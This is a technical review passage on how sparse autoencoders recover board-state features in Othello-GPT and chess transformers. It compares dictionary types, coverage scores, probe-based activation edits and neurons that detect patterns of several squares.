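### The geometry that each autoencoder assumes

Standard autoencoders assume that concepts are directions, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that each type of encoder adds its own assumptions. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a property only if such a boundary separates that property from everything else. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It can separate properties that differ in angle, but it uses the same number of features for every input.

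In a two-dimensional test with artificial clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate and at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate. Hindupur and colleagues found related differences in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in the image model DINOv2. They did not test large language models. They also studied only properties that exclude each other, whereas 64 statements about an Othello board, one for each square, are true at once.

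A ReLU feature can detect the state of a single square, since the linear probes already separate mine, theirs and empty with flat boundaries. It can also detect a line of five discs, as the encoder in the earlier calculation could, because a flat boundary separates that too. Which kind of feature the autoencoder learns therefore depends on the penalty and the data.

The fixed number of active features is more restrictive in Othello, because a code with one feature per disc needs more active features as the board fills. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 34$ would have more active features than it needs in the opening and too few after move 30, when it would have to combine squares or leave some out. If so, its coverage should be lower late in the game, which researchers could check by scoring each stage separately.

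## How far better-trained dictionaries close the gap

If the L1 penalty causes autoencoders to merge or miss squares, a different way of keeping features inactive should recover more squares. Since 2024, researchers have changed the penalty, the encoder, the width of the dictionary and the amount of training. Some of these changes produced more features that match a square, and the choice of dictionary strongly affects board reconstruction, but the best coverage score in Othello has stayed near 0.5.

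### Replacing the L1 penalty

Quaisley's rerun of Huben's method at layer 3 was the baseline for a wider experiment. He kept the model, the games and the scoring the same and changed how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. The most successful method was a leaky top-k activation. If $b$ is the $k$-th largest activation on an input, the function gives

$$T(f)_i = f_i \ \text{ if } f_i \ge b, \quad \text{ and } \ \frac{\epsilon}{b}\, f_i \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

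The $k$ largest activations stay as they are, and the rest shrink to at most $\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0 gives an ordinary top-k autoencoder. The table shows the best autoencoder Quaisley found with each method. It counts distinct properties, not features.

| Method | Properties matched, of 180 | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on $(\sum f_i)^2 / \sum f_i^2$ | 21 | 7.7% |
| Penalty on activations outside the $k$ largest | 28 | 12.3% |
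| L1 penalty | 29 | not given |
| Top-k, $k = 85$ | 34 | 13.2% |
| Smoothed L0 penalty | 38 | 7.9% |
| Number of active features chosen for each input | 43 | 18.5% |
| Leaky top-k, $k = 70$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 45 | 13.2% |

The best method matched about 50% more properties than the L1 penalty, but three-quarters of the properties still had no matching feature. Better reconstruction did not correspond to more matches. The two autoencoders with the least unexplained variance matched 21 and 38 properties, while the one with the most unexplained variance matched 43.

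The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the new methods. For each new method, Quaisley typically started by training 8 to 16 autoencoders, then counted the matches for the promising ones and used those counts to choose the next settings. For L1, he reports a single run with Huben's penalty weight, which Huben had tuned for tied weights at layer 6. An L1 autoencoder tuned for layer 3 might have matched more than 29. Quaisley described the experiments as a search for methods worth studying further, not strong evidence for replacing L1.

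The scoring may also favour the leaky version, because AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, not their size. Suppose a feature is among the $k$ largest in 60% of the positions where its property holds, and never when the property is false. Ordinary top-k sets it to zero everywhere else, and the ties give it an AUROC of $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.80$. The leak replaces those zeros with small activations. If these rank 80% of the remaining pairs correctly, the AUROC rises to $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.92$, and the feature passes the threshold without being strongly active any more often.

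The other two methods that clearly beat L1 also keep weak activations. The one that chooses how many features are active for each input had a small leak. The smoothed L0 penalty on each feature rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as the feature's activation goes from 0 to 10, so the penalty is only about 0.025 at an activation of 1. Setting the weak activations to zero and scoring again would show how much of the improvement depends on them. The leak may also have helped training, since 15.1% of the features were dead in the best ordinary top-k autoencoder and none were dead in the leaky ones.

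Quaisley wanted the number of active features to vary because some inputs seem to need more than others. Zhang had the same concern about top-k, which always activates $k$ features, and reports without giving figures that this severely harmed interpretability in early experiments. In simple early positions, and in late ones where the next move is easy to predict, the surplus features add noise. Zhang therefore used JumpReLU, which lets the number change with the position.

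A late position has more discs to represent but needs few features, possibly because Zhang trained the dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions. Predicting the next move may take little information when only one or two moves are legal.

### Shrinkage and three remedies

As well as keeping features inactive, the L1 penalty shrinks the active ones. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the encoder has two jobs. It decides which features are active, and it estimates how strongly each one contributes. The penalty is necessary for the first job but only introduces error into the second. Their gated autoencoder separates the two:

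$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The first factor is 1 for active features and 0 for the rest. The second gives the size of each activation, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. To save parameters, each feature uses the same direction in both factors, with a different scale and offset. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive values inside the gate. An additional loss term pushes those values to give a good reconstruction too, so that the gate learns to detect useful features. This makes each training step take about 50% more compute.

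On language models, gated autoencoders removed the shrinkage and needed about half as many active features for a similar reconstruction. It is less certain whether their features are easier to understand. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate features as interpretable (2), maybe interpretable (1) or not (0), without telling them which type of autoencoder each came from. The gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and the researchers concluded that the two types were similarly interpretable.

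A top-k autoencoder avoids the problem differently. It limits the number of active features directly, so it needs no penalty on their size.

Karvonen and colleagues proposed a third remedy, p-annealing, which changes the penalty gradually during training. At training step $s$ the penalty is

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s}.$$

The penalty is the L1 penalty when $p = 1$. As $p$ approaches 0, every positive activation contributes nearly the same amount, so the sum approaches L0. Starting with a low $p$ tends to trap training in a poor solution, so Karvonen and colleagues kept $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 of roughly 36,600 steps and then lowered it steadily to 0.2. They also adjusted $\lambda$ so that changes in $p$ did not abruptly change the penalty's strength.

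The reduction in shrinkage follows from the derivative. For one feature with activation $c$, the pressure towards zero is

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\lambda c^{p} = p \cdot \frac{\lambda c^{p}}{c}.$$

If the feature's total penalty $\lambda c^p$ stays the same, the pressure is proportional to $p$, so at $p = 0.2$ it is a fifth of what it would be under L1.

### Why less shrinkage need not mean more squares

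Uniform shrinkage doesn't affect either way of matching features to squares. If every activation of a feature is 20% too small, the order of the activations stays the same, and so does the AUROC. Coverage uses thresholds set as a fraction of the feature's own maximum, so it doesn't change either. The L1 penalty can therefore lower these scores only by affecting which directions the autoencoder learns or when its features fire. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found evidence that the penalty affects the directions, since rescaling a standard autoencoder's activations afterwards did not fully repair the autoencoder.

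Quaisley's results also suggest that shrinkage is not the main obstacle. The penalty in the first row of his table does not change when all activations are scaled together, so shrinking them all does not lower it. Autoencoders trained with this penalty still matched fewer properties than those trained with L1.

The remedies may even strengthen the preference for combination features. In the earlier example, replacing five single-square features with one combination feature lowered the L1 penalty from $5\lambda$ to $2.24\lambda$. With $p = 0.2$ the same change lowers the penalty from $5\lambda$ to

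$$\lambda\,(\sqrt{5})^{0.2} = 1.17\lambda,$$

a saving of 77% instead of 55%. An exact L0 penalty would save 80%. The closer the penalty gets to a true count of active features, the more an autoencoder gains by merging squares that often occur together. In a top-k autoencoder, a combination uses one of the $k$ places instead of five, which matters whenever places are scarce. Gating leaves the L1 saving roughly as it was, because the values inside the gate must still rebuild the activations.

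### Gated and p-annealed dictionaries on the board games

Karvonen and colleagues trained standard and gated autoencoders, each with and without p-annealing. Gating and p-annealing both greatly reduced shrinkage. P-annealing also consistently improved standard autoencoders on coverage and on the measures that need no labels. Their coverage was then comparable to that of gated autoencoders, which take more compute to train, although in chess the gated ones recovered more of the model's loss.

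In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen later added top-k autoencoders to the chess comparison. P-annealed autoencoders typically had the best coverage, even though gated ones scored very similarly on L0 and loss recovered. For Othello, Karvonen and colleagues report only the best coverage across all four types, 0.52.

Too little training, one suggested explanation for Huben's results, can't be the only reason that so many properties lack a good feature. Huben made four passes over 100,000 games, or about 24 million activation vectors. Karvonen and colleagues trained on 300 million, more than 12 times as many, and also used the accurate model of Li and colleagues and much wider dictionaries. Many properties still lacked a good feature, though even longer training might help.

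The advantage of 8,192 features over 4,096 holds across a range of sparsity levels, though it appears only in coverage and board reconstruction. For the standard type, the coverage plots show two parallel lines, one for each width. The extra capacity may have let the autoencoder separate more squares. Selection could also raise the score, because coverage uses the best feature for each property, and the best of twice as many features tends to match a little better even if the features are no cleaner. Comparing the wide dictionary with a random half of its features would help separate the two effects.

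Another approach is to widen the game model instead of adding an autoencoder. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained chess models with MLP layers of different widths and measured the coverage of individual neurons in the sixth layer. Coverage reached 0.53 with 8,192 neurons. A narrower model with a 4,096-feature autoencoder, which had a similar number of parameters overall, reached 0.45. Coverage uses the best match for each property, so part of the wider layer's lead may come from having twice as many candidates. Sparser neuron activity usually raised coverage too, though the sparsest setting was not always the best.

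### Nested dictionaries

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which are designed to prevent a specific feature from firing in place of a general one. None of the remedies above does this directly. The features form an ordered series of groups. The autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations from the first group alone, then from the first two groups, and so on up to the full dictionary, and the loss sums the errors from every stage. If a general feature in the first group stopped firing whenever a more specific feature in a later group fired, the early reconstructions would get worse.

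This seems to work in language models. On the model Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions, the method Leask and colleagues had used to break features into parts. For the largest dictionaries, it explained 55% of the variance in the directions of an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder but only 42% for a Matryoshka one, which suggests that the Matryoshka features had fewer parts in common. (BatchTopK limits the average number of active features over a batch of inputs, so the number can vary from one input to the next.)

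The advantage did not carry over to the chess model. At L0 values up to 150, Matryoshka autoencoders had about the same coverage and board reconstruction as standard, p-annealed, gated and top-k ones, and at higher L0 they did slightly worse. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that the model's small size may explain the decline, since 150 active features is a lot for a vector of 512 numbers.

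Othello might be a fairer test than chess of whether nested dictionaries can recover single squares. The first group in a nested dictionary usually holds 1/32 of the features, or 256 in a dictionary of 8,192. That is enough for each of the 192 Othello square states to have its own feature, but too few for the 768 chess properties.

Another option is to train the dictionary on the game model's predictions (end-to-end training). Zhang did this but did not score coverage, so those results can't show whether the method improves it.

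### Eight types at similar sparsity

Cao and colleagues made the broadest comparison on Othello, using the original Othello-GPT and a collection of 516 trained autoencoders. They compared eight types from the half with 8,192 features: standard, p-annealed, gated, gated with p-annealing, top-k, BatchTopK, SpaDE and CosineSpaDE. SpaDE activates each feature according to how close the input is to that feature's learned prototype. CosineSpaDE is a variant that uses the angle between them instead of the distance.

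Different types of autoencoder have very different levels of sparsity, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Cao and colleagues first found the best setting for each of the eight types, using an equally weighted average of coverage, board reconstruction, loss recovered and variance explained. The average L0 at those settings was 219. They then chose the autoencoder of each type with the L0 closest to 219, regardless of its scores. The eight chosen had L0 values between 184 and 260.

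Even at this similar sparsity, board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. A poor choice of dictionary can therefore roughly halve the score, and Huben's original L1 autoencoder may have lost some of the board this way. Cao and colleagues print only these two reconstruction scores from the comparison, and they show the scores of individual autoencoders in the wider collection only as points in a plot. Each type is represented by one autoencoder, and some may do better at another L0, though CosineSpaDE could not get above an L0 of about 184 at any setting. Training also differed, as five of the eight were autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues had released, trained on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on standardised ones.

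Coverage has much less room for improvement. It peaked near 0.5 in a sweep of every autoencoder type over a wide range of L0, or about 0.75 after dividing by the ceiling of 0.667. The three types missing from the 2024 work (BatchTopK, SpaDE and CosineSpaDE) did not noticeably raise the peak.

Better training can recover much of the information that a poor dictionary loses and give more squares a good feature of their own. So far, it has not produced a dictionary in which most disc states have a nearly perfect feature. A shortage of active features does not easily explain this, because an L0 of 219 would allow one for each of the 64 squares and leave 155 for everything else. The training loss may still favour features for combinations of squares at that level of activity, or the model itself may store some of the board in such combinations.

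## Chess models

In Othello, a statement that a particular square holds a particular player's disc is true in about a quarter of positions on average, which is high for an autoencoder feature. Chess has many more possible statements about which piece is on which square but no more pieces, so each statement is usually true much less often. If autoencoders missed Othello squares mainly because these statements are true so often, they should recover chess squares much better. But in tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the best coverage was 0.48 in chess and 0.52 in Othello.

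### Scoring pieces on squares

The 768 chess properties cover six kinds of piece in two colours on 64 squares. As in Othello, the activations came from the residual stream after the sixth layer. Karvonen and colleagues recorded them only at the full stop after each move number, as in "2.Nf3", just before White moves. Partway through a move, for example after the "f" in "Nf3", it isn't clear what the current board should be.

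Scoring features only on White's turns also avoids a problem of perspective, because the chess model represents pieces relative to the player to move. One feature seemed to respond to a knight on either e2 or e7. It may respond to an opposing knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back rank, which is e2 when Black is to move and e7 when White is. If such a feature were scored on both players' turns, it would match neither square well.

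| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders, randomly initialised model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoders, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Reconstruction is again much higher than coverage, but it is further below the probes' scores than in Othello, where reconstruction reached 0.95. An appendix to the paper gives lower scores for the trained chess model, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, and doesn't explain the difference. The random model and the probes have the same scores in both places.

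The scores leave out pieces on their starting squares. Most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so anyone who knows how far the game has progressed can guess much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues showed this with an autoencoder trained on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.01 without those pieces and 0.52 with them.

This exclusion may slightly lower the highest possible coverage. Of the properties, 32 describe pieces on their starting squares, and another 32 can never be true because a pawn cannot stand on the first or last rank. If all 64 count as zero in the average, a perfect dictionary would score 0.92, and the reported 0.48 would correspond to an average F1 of 0.52 for the remaining properties.

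### Threats, pins and surface text

Some chess features match a single square. One from Karvonen and colleagues detects a knight on f3 that belongs to the player to move. Others respond to a relationship between pieces wherever it occurs on the board. One fires when a rook threatens a queen. Another fires when a player blocks a diagonal check with a piece, which leaves that piece pinned (it can't move without exposing the king). All three have a precision above 0.95 for the property they detect.

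Many other features reflect only the surface of the text, such as the presence of certain tokens. Karvonen and colleagues call these features uninteresting and don't say how many there are. They contribute less to the score in chess than in Othello. An Othello token gives the square of the latest disc, so a feature for that token predicts part of the board. A chess token is a single character, and the "f" in "Nf3" specifies neither the piece nor the full square. This may be why the random chess model scored only 0.01 on reconstruction, compared with 0.08 for the random Othello model.

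### Strategy properties

Karvonen and colleagues also scored 140 chess properties that matter for legal moves or strategy. Twelve describe the whole position, such as whether the player to move is in check. The others describe, for each of the 64 squares, whether the opponent threatens it and whether the player can legally move there. These properties have no Othello equivalent, because the Othello model learned from random games.

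The table shows F1 scores for most of these properties, ordered by the gap between the best feature from the trained model and the best from the random model. The scores come from the appendix with the lower figures for piece positions, so they may also understate how well the best dictionaries perform.

| Property, for the player to move | Linear probe | Best feature, trained model | Best feature, random model |
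|---|---|---|---|
| Is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Has a fork on major pieces | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Can legally move to a given square | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| May still castle | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Faces a threat on a given square | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Has a pinned piece | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
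| Has two like pieces that can reach one square | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Still has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The high score for having a queen means little, because the random model's best feature scores almost as high. A feature that always fires would score 0.93 if the player had a queen in 87% of positions. The perfect score for check is also weaker evidence than it looks, because chess notation marks a checking move with a plus sign, as in "Bxc3+". The model can detect check by carrying that character forward, without working out where the pieces are.

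En passant is a better test. This pawn capture is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn advances two squares and lands beside one of the player's own pawns. The notation doesn't show that the capture is available, so the model has to combine the latest move with the position of the player's pawns. A single feature still scored 0.90 on this test.

The autoencoder may not be the only reason forks and pins are poorly recovered. Linear probes scored below 0.95 on six kinds of property, including these two. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent these properties linearly, and say that more experiments are needed to establish whether it represents them at all. For capturing the queen, the labelled features together scored 0.62, close to the probe's 0.66, so the autoencoder lost little of what the linear probe could find.

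Pins also show how narrow features lower both scores. The feature for blocking a diagonal check is precise, but most pins arise in other ways. Together, the high-precision features scored 0.20 for pins. If their precision stayed near 0.95 on new games, they detected only about one pin in nine.

### Rarer properties, similar coverage

A chessboard has at most 32 pieces, so on average each of the 768 properties is true in at most 4.2% of positions. The average for the 128 Othello disc properties is 27%. Most combinations of chess piece and square are rare, but some are much more common than average, such as a white knight on f3, where human players often put it early in the game.

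By the earlier L1 penalty calculation, the feature for an average Othello disc property disappears at a penalty about a quarter lower than the feature for an average chess property of the same strength does. Activations also shrink less in chess than in Othello. Both differences suggest that chess squares should be easier to recover.

The two coverage scores are not directly comparable, because F1 depends on how often a property is true. A feature that always fires would average up to 0.42 in Othello but at most 0.08 in chess. A fairer comparison measures how far the autoencoders get from the random model's score towards the probes' score:

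$$\frac{0.48 - 0.11}{0.98 - 0.11} = 0.43 \ \text{ in chess}, \qquad \frac{0.52 - 0.27}{0.99 - 0.27} = 0.35 \ \text{ in Othello.}$$

Chess scores slightly higher on this measure. But if the Othello code divides by 192 instead of 128, the corrected Othello figure is 0.64, well above the chess figure. Chess does not do much better in either case, so the high density of Othello properties is probably not the main reason that autoencoders miss them.

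This is an inference from two models that differ in many ways, and some of the differences could hide a real benefit from lower density. The largest dictionaries have 64 features per disc property in Othello but only about 11 per piece property in chess. The chess model also has to track characters, move numbers and player skill, which take up features that could otherwise represent the board. Its training games come from people, who repeat the same openings, so some groups of pieces occur together often enough for the autoencoder to give the group its own feature. Coverage also gives a very rare property the same weight as a common one, even though 1,000 games may contain few examples of the rare one.

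The games are more alike in how many properties are true at once. A code with one feature per piece or disc needs up to 32 active features in chess and 34 on an average Othello board. Merging pieces or discs into combination features should therefore reduce the number of active features by a similar amount in both games, even though each chess property is rarer. If this reduction explains the low coverage, the two games should give similar results.

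A test within one chess dictionary would avoid most of the differences between Othello and chess. Researchers could plot the best F1 for each property against how often the property is true, after adjusting for the effect of frequency on F1. Rarity alone doesn't explain why some properties lack a good feature, because the two examples from the slides, a white pawn on b6 and a black queen on h7, are both uncommon and only the pawn has one.

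### Networks that receive the board as input

Karvonen and colleagues' chess model has to compute the position from a list of moves. Most other chess networks receive the position directly, so finding a knight on f3 takes no computation. Autoencoders have found clean piece features in these networks, but this is easier than recovering squares from a model that receives only moves.

The clearest piece features come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. Its transformer version has a separate activation vector for each of the 64 squares. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on the MLPs and a similar sparse decomposition on the attention layers. In the first layer, one feature detects the player's own pawns and another detects opposing knights, both with 100% precision and recall in a sample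 of positions.

Both features can fire on more than one square. The pawn feature fires on every square that holds one of the player's pawns, and the position of the vector shows which square it is. Twelve such features would cover all 768 piece properties. A model that takes moves as input must represent the whole board in one vector, so its dictionary needs a separate feature for each piece on each square.

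Lin and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the pawn feature. In one position, White could give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%. Switching off the pawn feature on g2 alone raised the probability to 90.6%. Removing the g2 pawn from the board raised it to 91.7%, so the feature accounts for almost all of that pawn's effect on the move. Zhang had to switch off nine or ten features to change how an Othello model treated one disc.

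Tactical features were less complete. A feature for checkmate threats by the opposing queen had 67% precision and 10% recall. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to rules broader than the features they describe. This probably also explains the low scores on pins in the move-based model.

*Chessformer* (2026), by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, reports many features for forks and pins in a network that predicts human moves and has one vector per square. The features come from a transcoder with 8,192 features that covers two middle layers. They activated most strongly on the squares involved in the tactic, and some made sense only when the researchers looked at where on the board they activated. The researchers annotated the first 20 features in each layer, an arbitrary order, to avoid selecting favourable examples. They relied on the strongest activations and did not measure precision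 or recall.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) studied an older version of Leela Chess Zero, a convolutional network that processes the board much like an image. Poupart trained an autoencoder on pairs of positions, the current one and a later one from either a good or a poorer line of play, to separate features for planning from features for the current board. About 73 of the 2,048 features were active at a time, and they explained 81% of the variance. Hand-picked features seemed to respond to rook threats and to the protection of pieces.

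The features did not separate good lines from poorer ones well. A linear classifier that used all of them had an F1 of only 0.58. Poupart also lists features tied to a single square among the unwanted results. One fires mostly on a1, apparently regardless of what is on it, so it would not count as a board-state feature either.

Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players at a given rating, is the network closest to the move-based models. It receives the board as input, but *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) averaged Maia-2's MLP output into one vector per position before training autoencoders. The paper chose dictionaries of 16,384 features based on the AUROC of the best feature for each of 93 concepts, 64 of which concerned piece locations.

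The researchers then amplified features related to a threat or another chess concept in positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. The chosen features therefore influence the moves. But the researchers could amplify up to 20 at once, so the experiment doesn't show that any concept is represented by a single feature.

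Coverage scores for Maia-2 would help explain the low scores in the move-based models. If Maia-2's dictionaries also had low coverage of piece positions, the cause would more likely be packing the whole board into one vector than working out the board from moves.

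## Whether single squares are the units the model uses

Coverage penalizes the autoencoder for every square or piece that lacks a good feature. This is fair only if the model stores each square separately. The accuracy of the linear probes doesn't establish that, because it shows only that one can decode the squares from the activations. The model might not use the squares to predict moves, and it might not give each square a direction independent of the other squares and of anything that combines several of them.

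### Editing a square changes the predicted moves

To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations partway through a prediction. They chose a target board that differed from the real one in a single square. They then used their non-linear probe to find a small change to the activations that would bring the probe's reading closer to the target, made that change, and repeated the process. They edited the activations at the latest move in one layer and in every layer after it, because editing only one layer would leave later layers with information from before the change.

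Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition per layer,

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p,$$

where $p$ is the linear probe's direction for the new state of the square and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

In the example position after f5 and f6, if e5 were black instead of white, e6 would become illegal for Black, and c3 and g7 would become legal. If a model uses its representation of e5, editing that representation from "theirs" to "mine" should change its predicted legal moves in the same three ways.

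To score an edit, Nanda and colleagues took the model's $N$ most likely moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They counted as errors any illegal moves in this set and any legal moves missing from it. The table shows the average number of errors over 1,000 test positions.

| Change to the board | No edit | Edit with the non-linear probe | Edit with the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
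| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both methods remove at least 95% of the errors. Baldwin also reported nearly perfect edits with linear probe directions on his retrained model. In a control from *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), replacing the activations with an average from the ten nearest states in the training data never produced a successful edit in Othello, which suggests that the details of the board matter.

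The model might still have a second copy of the board that the probes miss. Singh and colleagues looked for one in an appendix to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They trained a probe on the residual stream after the sixth layer, removed the two directions that distinguish a square's three states, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, and they concluded that the representation is unique. The drop is large, but a probe with no information could score close to 50% by answering "empty" every time, so either the score gives the three states equal weight or the second probe trained badly. The experiment also didn't test whether d5 and f5 stay as readable as before when the directions for e5 are removed, as they should if those directions are independent of the rest.

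### Why a successful edit does not identify the unit

Disc flips also pass this kind of test, though the effect is weaker than for a square's colour. When Nanda and colleagues took a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted their probe's direction for that flip, the average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, so the model evidently responds to flips too.

There is also a more general problem. Suppose two squares have directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ and states $s_1$ and $s_2$, each +1 for mine and −1 for theirs. Their contribution to the activations is

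$$s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 = \frac{s_1+s_2}{2}\,(d_1+d_2) + \frac{s_1-s_2}{2}\,(d_1-d_2).$$

The left side uses one direction per square, while the right side uses one direction for what the squares have in common and another for how they differ. Both give the same vector, and flipping the first square adds $2d_1$ to it under either description. A successful edit therefore shows that the model responds to changes in this part of activation space, but many sets of directions could describe that part equally well. The neurons that take these activations as input are better evidence, because they are non-linear and so may respond to some directions differently from others.

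### Edits in chess

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, made similar edits to a 12-layer chess model they had trained on human games. They took the piece that the model was about to move and tried to remove it from the model's board by subtracting the probe direction for that piece on its square. They scored each edit by the share of the model's probability that fell on moves that would be legal without the piece.

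Before the edit, the model gave 41.0% of its probability to moves that would be legal once the piece was removed. This share was low because the model puts about 60% of its probability on its top move on average, and removing the piece makes that move illegal. Of nearly 500,000 edits of all kinds, those made with the linear probe raised the share to 88.8% on average. The model gives 99.7% to legal moves on an unedited board, so these edits closed about four-fifths of the gap. A random vector of the same length left the model's top move unchanged 98.75% of the time, so disturbance alone did not cause the effect.

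Removing a piece from the chess model is effective but less exact than removing a disc from Othello-GPT, though the scores for the two models measure different things. Davis and colleagues used the same strength for every edit, and choosing it separately for each position might have helped. The probe direction may also contain information about other pieces.

They then tried the same edits with gated autoencoders of 12,288 features, but these had almost no effect. The edits scored 41%, about the same as making no edit. They think the autoencoder divides the activations into parts that help reconstruction but don't match chess concepts. This would support the view that autoencoders miss something the model uses, but the two methods they tried don't isolate that cause.

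In one method, they trained a linear probe on the features. It classified the board much worse than probes on the residual stream, at best matching the residual-stream probe for the third layer. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear probe on the features can compute anything that a linear probe on the reconstruction can. The poor result therefore means that the reconstruction has lost much of the information about the board or that the probe trained badly, since features that match single squares poorly can't explain it on their own.

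For the other method, they averaged the features over positions with the piece and over positions without it, and used the difference. Decoding that difference gives the difference between the average reconstructions. With a good autoencoder, this nearly equals the difference between the average raw activations, so the features add little. The vector might have failed because positions with and without a given piece also differ in other ways, such as the stage of the game. Making the same edit without an autoencoder would settle the question, but Davis and colleagues don't report it.

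### Does the model represent the board or the moves?

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If the model represents the board, its activations for those sequences should be similar. Davis and colleagues compared activations for pairs of sequences that reached the same chess position with activations for random pairs. The same-position activations were more alike by about 0.5 to 1 standard deviations in the early layers, and by more than 5 in some of the deepest layers.

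Othello models may differ in this respect. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that the model trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. The model trained on random games doesn't have this problem. Nearly all the autoencoder research uses the random-game model, so the features it finds should mostly concern the board. But lines of discs and legal moves are also facts about the board, so this isn't evidence that the model uses single squares rather than combinations of them.

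### Neurons that detect patterns of several squares

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) treated each MLP neuron as an on/off detector. They compared its firing on 60,000 boards with the patterns that make a move legal in one direction, such as "e5 is theirs and e4 is mine" for a move on e6.

Each of 610 neurons detected a group of patterns with an F1 above 0.99, where all the patterns in the group made the same move legal. In the fifth, sixth and seventh layers, neurons of this kind covered 75.2% of the 1,036 possible patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the F1 threshold was lowered to 0.9 and neurons that detected patterns for more than one move were included.

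Coverage of the patterns the model needs is probably higher still. A square-by-square count gives 960 patterns for the 60 squares where players can move and 76 for the central four, for a total of 1,036. The model doesn't need those 76, because nobody can play on the central squares. If none of the matched patterns belong to the central squares, the two figures become 81% and 98%.

Removing these neurons had a modest effect. In the fourth to seventh layers, switching off a neuron lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, switching off a neuron raised the probability of its move by 15 points, so those neurons seem to lower the probability of legal moves that would otherwise get too much. These results come from an interim report.

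Singh and colleagues extended the search to every neuron and allowed more general rules. Their decision trees, which Zhang later adapted for autoencoder features, applied at most four tests in a row to the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, or 45%, the tree explained more than 70% of the variance. Linear regression, which can only add up separate contributions, did worse than the trees, as one would expect if the neurons respond to several conditions together.

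They then tested whether the neurons have the effects that the trees predict. For each playable square, they chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that detect one of them. Outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases where the pattern those neurons detect made it legal, but in only 7.9% of cases where the other pattern did. The neurons therefore contribute to the predictions in the way the trees describe. In most cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the model must help to identify the same legal moves.

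### Squares as inputs to the patterns

Nearly half of a layer's neurons seem to work with combinations of squares, but they seem to form these combinations from information about single squares in the residual stream. They are therefore not clear evidence against single squares as units. Singh and colleagues could tell which squares a neuron responds to from the overlap between its input weights and the probe directions. They also trained trees on the probes' readings of the activations, and these performed about as well as trees trained on the true board.

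Storing the state of each square also saves computation, because the average square appears in about 68 of the 960 patterns. A model that stores the state of e5 can work it out once and use it in every pattern that includes e5, instead of working it out from the moves each time.

This explanation also fits a remark in the discussion of Huben's post that the model mostly uses the board directions in its middle layers, even though probes read them better in later layers. The pattern neurons are concentrated just after the middle. Once they have identified the legal moves, the model needs information about the squares less, but a probe can still find it because earlier layers have already added it to the residual stream.

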